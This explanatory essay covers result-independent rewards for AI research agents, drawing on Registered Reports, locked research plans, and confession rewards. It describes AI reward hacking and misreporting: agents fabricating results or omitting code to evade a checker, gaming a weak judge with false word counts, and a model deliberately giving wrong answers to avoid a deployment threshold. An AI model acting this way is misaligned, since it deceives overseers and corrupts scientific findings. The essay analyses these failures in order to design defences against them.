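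The least realistic assumption is that the checker's recall stays fixed. Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a training signal, which would reward honest work but also any fabrication that FabScore can't detect. If recall fell from 80% to 50% during training, the share of papers to audit would rise from 25% to 40%. An agent could also leave out its code to avoid being penalised, because FabScore classes a claim without code as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Developers who train on such a score would have to penalise missing code and regularly test the checker with newly planted errors.

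## Can the reward be made independent of the result?

The reward can mostly be made independent of the result. A developer can score an agent's plan before the experiment runs, then reward the agent for following the plan and reporting everything, so that a null result gets the same reward as a positive one. This removes the gain from faking a good result, whereas audits make faking riskier. Scientific journals have used a version of this approach since 2013, with encouraging results. Developers have tried only parts of it on AI systems.

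### How journals do it

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and analysis plan, with a timestamp, before anyone knows the results. Readers can then check which tests the researchers had intended to run. However, a preregistered null result can still go unpublished, because a journal can reject the paper after seeing the result.

Registered Reports deal with this by moving the journal's decision earlier. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Authors first submit only an introduction, their methods and any pilot data. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers assess whether the question is important, the hypotheses are logical and the methods are sound. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow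 the plan. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they may add exploratory analyses.

Scheel and colleagues' *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the Registered Reports.

A difference in the hypotheses tested can't easily explain why 96% of results in ordinary papers are positive. Authors may choose different hypotheses for Registered Reports, such as doubtful claims they want to replicate, and this would lower the share of positive results even if the ordinary papers were unbiased. But if a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, the share of positive results under honest reporting is πW + (1 − π)α, where W is power and α is the significance level. With power of 0.8 and α of 0.05,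 the Registered Reports' 44% would mean that about half of their hypotheses were true. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, only 80% of their results would be positive.

*Registered reports*, a study of a parapsychology journal, is a useful second test because most scientists think parapsychological effects don't exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. In the registered papers, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the others (21.5% to 36.4%). Differences in topic did not explain the gap, but more careful researchers may have been more likely to register.

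Preregistration seems to have a smaller effect when most papers have no guarantee of publication. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons in psychology. In one, 64% of preregistered studies had positive results, against 79% of the others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. Both comparisons included some Registered Reports, so the effect of preregistration alone may be even smaller.

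### The same scheme for an agent

The journal's procedure translates into five steps.

1. The agent submits a plan that names the data, code, number of runs and statistical test, and the conclusion it will draw from each possible result.
2. The harness stores the plan where the agent can't edit it, with a hash and an outside timestamp.
3. A reviewer scores the plan.
4. The harness runs the experiment from the stored plan.
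5. A checker compares the paper and the logs with the plan, and scores how faithfully the agent followed it and how completely it reported the results.

Software for the second step already exists. A small tool called *prereg* records a plan's hash and the time, makes the file read-only, and keeps a chained log of later changes. Each log entry can record whether the researcher had seen results when making the change. A research agent's harness would also have to store its own copy where the agent can't access it.

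Suppose the agent from the invented classifier experiment plans to train each method with five seeds and ten passes through the data, and to claim a difference only if a t-test gives p < 0.05. A reviewer gives the plan 4 points out of 5, because five seeds would detect a true gain of one point slightly less than half the time. The agent can earn 3 more points for following the plan and 2 for reporting every run and drawing whichever conclusion the planned test supports.

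| What happens | Plan | Following it | Reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The methods score 71.0% and 71.1% (p = 0.84), and the paper reports no detectable difference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| The new method scores 73.0% (p = 0.004), and the paper reports a gain | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| The result is null, but the paper reports only the best seed | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| The result is null, so the agent secretly gives its method thirty passes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
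| The program crashes, and the paper says so | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The null result and the positive result earn the same reward. If the checker sees only the paper, it may give the third and fourth agents 9 points as well, but they still gain nothing by cheating. If good results were rewarded, cheating would earn them more.

The last row matters because an agent can also fabricate results to make a failed experiment look finished, as Claude Code did in Chen and colleagues' audit. If only completed experiments earned full marks, agents would still have an incentive to do this. Rewarding an honest report of a crash removes that incentive, but an agent could then propose experiments that are bound to crash, so the reviewer has to mark down plans that aren't feasible.

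### What developers have tried

The third step, scoring the plan, has been used in real training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals from published papers, with ten grading criteria for each. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, which a frozen copy of the original model graded against the criteria. Nobody ran the experiments, so the reward could not depend on their results. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

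Early in training, the model also raised its score by writing much longer plans, without planning better. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, and language-model judges tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues responded with a strict length limit. Their criteria may also favour conventional plans, because the criteria come from accepted papers.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, presented at ICML 2026, used locked predictions in a working research agent. The agent ran simulated experiments on how four-legged robots navigate. Each experiment had a card that recorded the agent's prediction and the outcome, and nobody could change the card afterwards. The agent disproved one of its own hypotheses. The example shows that an agent can work under such a rule, but not how much the rule reduces misreporting.

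Human researchers who study language models have started to preregister too. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) studied the internal geometry of Google's Gemma model and reported the opposite of its preregistered prediction. Such studies are still uncommon, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments in which agents are the subjects. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists should have to register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before testing it. None of the work described here trained an agent on all five steps.

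### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. But a researcher who labels texts with a language model can find a prompt that gives the desired result and then "preregister" it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that the researcher settle the procedure using current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the final analysis with the first of these to be released.

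Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the second, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries, and the later day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

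Most hacks failed on the next model. The protocol would have stopped 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

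In their detailed results for the diary task, 24% of all usable combinations of model and settings crossed the 53% line. Settings that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so a cheat gained almost nothing by reusing them. In the review task, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, so some hacks did carry over. Many of the diary hacks were also very weak. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level at which Thomas and colleagues say a one-sided test would be significant. The study is therefore weaker evidence about hacks strong enough to produce a publishable p-value.

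The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the diary data, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for the next eligible release would have been about ten days.

Waiting for a better model would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search again once it arrived. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations. A researcher could also register several hacks in secret. If each has an independent 27% chance of surviving, five registrations give a 79% chance that at least one survives. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every registration public.

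The method covers only analyses in which a language model produces the data. It can't help an agent that trains image classifiers on an existing dataset with existing code. Thomas and colleagues propose building the method into research agents, but in their study they tested models as labelling tools, and people chose the procedure.

### A separate reward for owning up

If developers can't make the main reward independent of the result, they can add a second reward that doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its answer and then writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A separate scorer rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on the task therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating, and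 earns a second one if it admits what it did.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases in which it misbehaved. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

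In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge that was bad at counting words to train a model to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence of a different length, and the judge accepted the false count. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more honest during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this might happen. If an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance, training will favour the hack. A lie in the confession may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest admission can point to the line of code that implements the hack, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time,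 confessing honestly will get more reward on average than lying.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that the misbehavior had caused it to fail an instruction. Results got worse on one test, in which the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a threshold that would stop its deployment. It usually admitted that the answers were wrong without saying why it had given them. Because the confessions follow a fixed format, they can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

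A LessWrong reply, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, argues that honesty may not remain the easiest option. If a model reports no problems, or admits only a minor one, checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original work. A research agent could confess to using a small dataset but omit that it gave the baseline less training. Such misleading confessions may earn more reward as models get better at predicting which lies will go undetected.

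OpenAI tested confessions on hallucination, instruction-breaking, reward hacking and scheming, but not on research papers. Confessions would suit research well, since they could list every run and every departure from the plan. But a confession doesn't correct the paper, so someone has to act on it. If a system writes twenty drafts and discards those with serious confessions, the drafts it keeps will include any whose confessions missed a serious problem, even though training never punished honest confessions.

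### How an agent could get around a locked plan

An agent could secretly run the experiment first and then submit whatever worked as its plan. A harness can prevent this by locking the plan before it releases the test data and chooses the random seeds, so the agent cannot try 20 seeds and register the best. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, followed similar rules. Its developers only used cases they had already examined for diagnosis, limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. Once they had seen the formal test data, they could not tune a new version on it and present the same data as fresh confirmation.

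Sealing doesn't work for public datasets, because the agent's model may have learned during training which methods do well on them. New data are safer. Signed logs can reveal some pilot runs.

An agent can still p-hack after its plan is locked if the plan is vague. If the plan doesn't say which of three metrics, two datasets and two exclusion rules the agent will use, it allows 12 analyses. With independent tests and no real effect, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 46% of the time. The harness could require the agent to submit its analysis as a finished program and run it on made-up data before accepting the plan. The program would stop if it needed a decision that the plan doesn't contain.

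The hash shows whether someone changed the plan, but not whether the experiment followed it. The harness should therefore start the runs itself from the locked settings and check the logs against those settings. It should also let the agent fix real faults, because a strict reward for following the plan would otherwise reward the agent for completing a broken experiment.

In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) froze his hypotheses and success criteria before comparing how well language models from two companies found gaps in software tests. An early analysis found a difference with p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, but almost all of it came from an output limit that cut off the wordier model's answers. A later review caught the error, and the corrected comparison found no clear difference. Otterson had committed in advance to publishing even a null result, and he released a log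 of deviations from the plan. An equivalent reward for an agent would give full marks for a correction if the agent disclosed it, and none otherwise.

If the result doesn't affect the reward, an agent may choose safe, dull questions. This doesn't seem to be much of a problem in Registered Reports by human researchers. In a study summarised by *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated Registered Reports no lower than similar ordinary papers for novelty or creativity, and much higher for rigour. But human authors have curiosity and reputations, which may keep their questions interesting. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* also warns that reliable findings don't necessarily add up to useful knowledge.

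For agents, the reviewer could ask several independent forecasters to predict the result and give more points when the forecasters are uncertain. A yes-or-no result that they consider 50% likely provides 1 bit of information on average, and one they consider 95% likely provides only 0.29 bits. This score is still independent of what the experiment finds. The reviewer would also have to judge importance, because a result can be uncertain but unimportant, like that of a coin toss.

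An agent that earns the same reward for a null result may also stop trying to find anything. It could write a weak version of its method, see it fail, and still receive full reward. One remedy is a positive control, an extra test with an effect that a sound experiment should detect. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used one in a preregistered study of methods that change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The main test gave a negative verdict, which could have meant that the test was impossible to pass, but a case with a strong expected effect then passed it in two model families. Developers could similarly plant an effect and deduct points if a research agent's experiment misses it.

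Developers could also reward promising results while the agent explores, then switch to the result-blind reward when it tests its best idea on sealed data. They would probably still prefer agents that make more discoveries, so some pressure for positive results would return when they choose which agent to keep. If they counted only discoveries from locked plans and complete logs, an agent would have fewer ways to raise its total without a real discovery.
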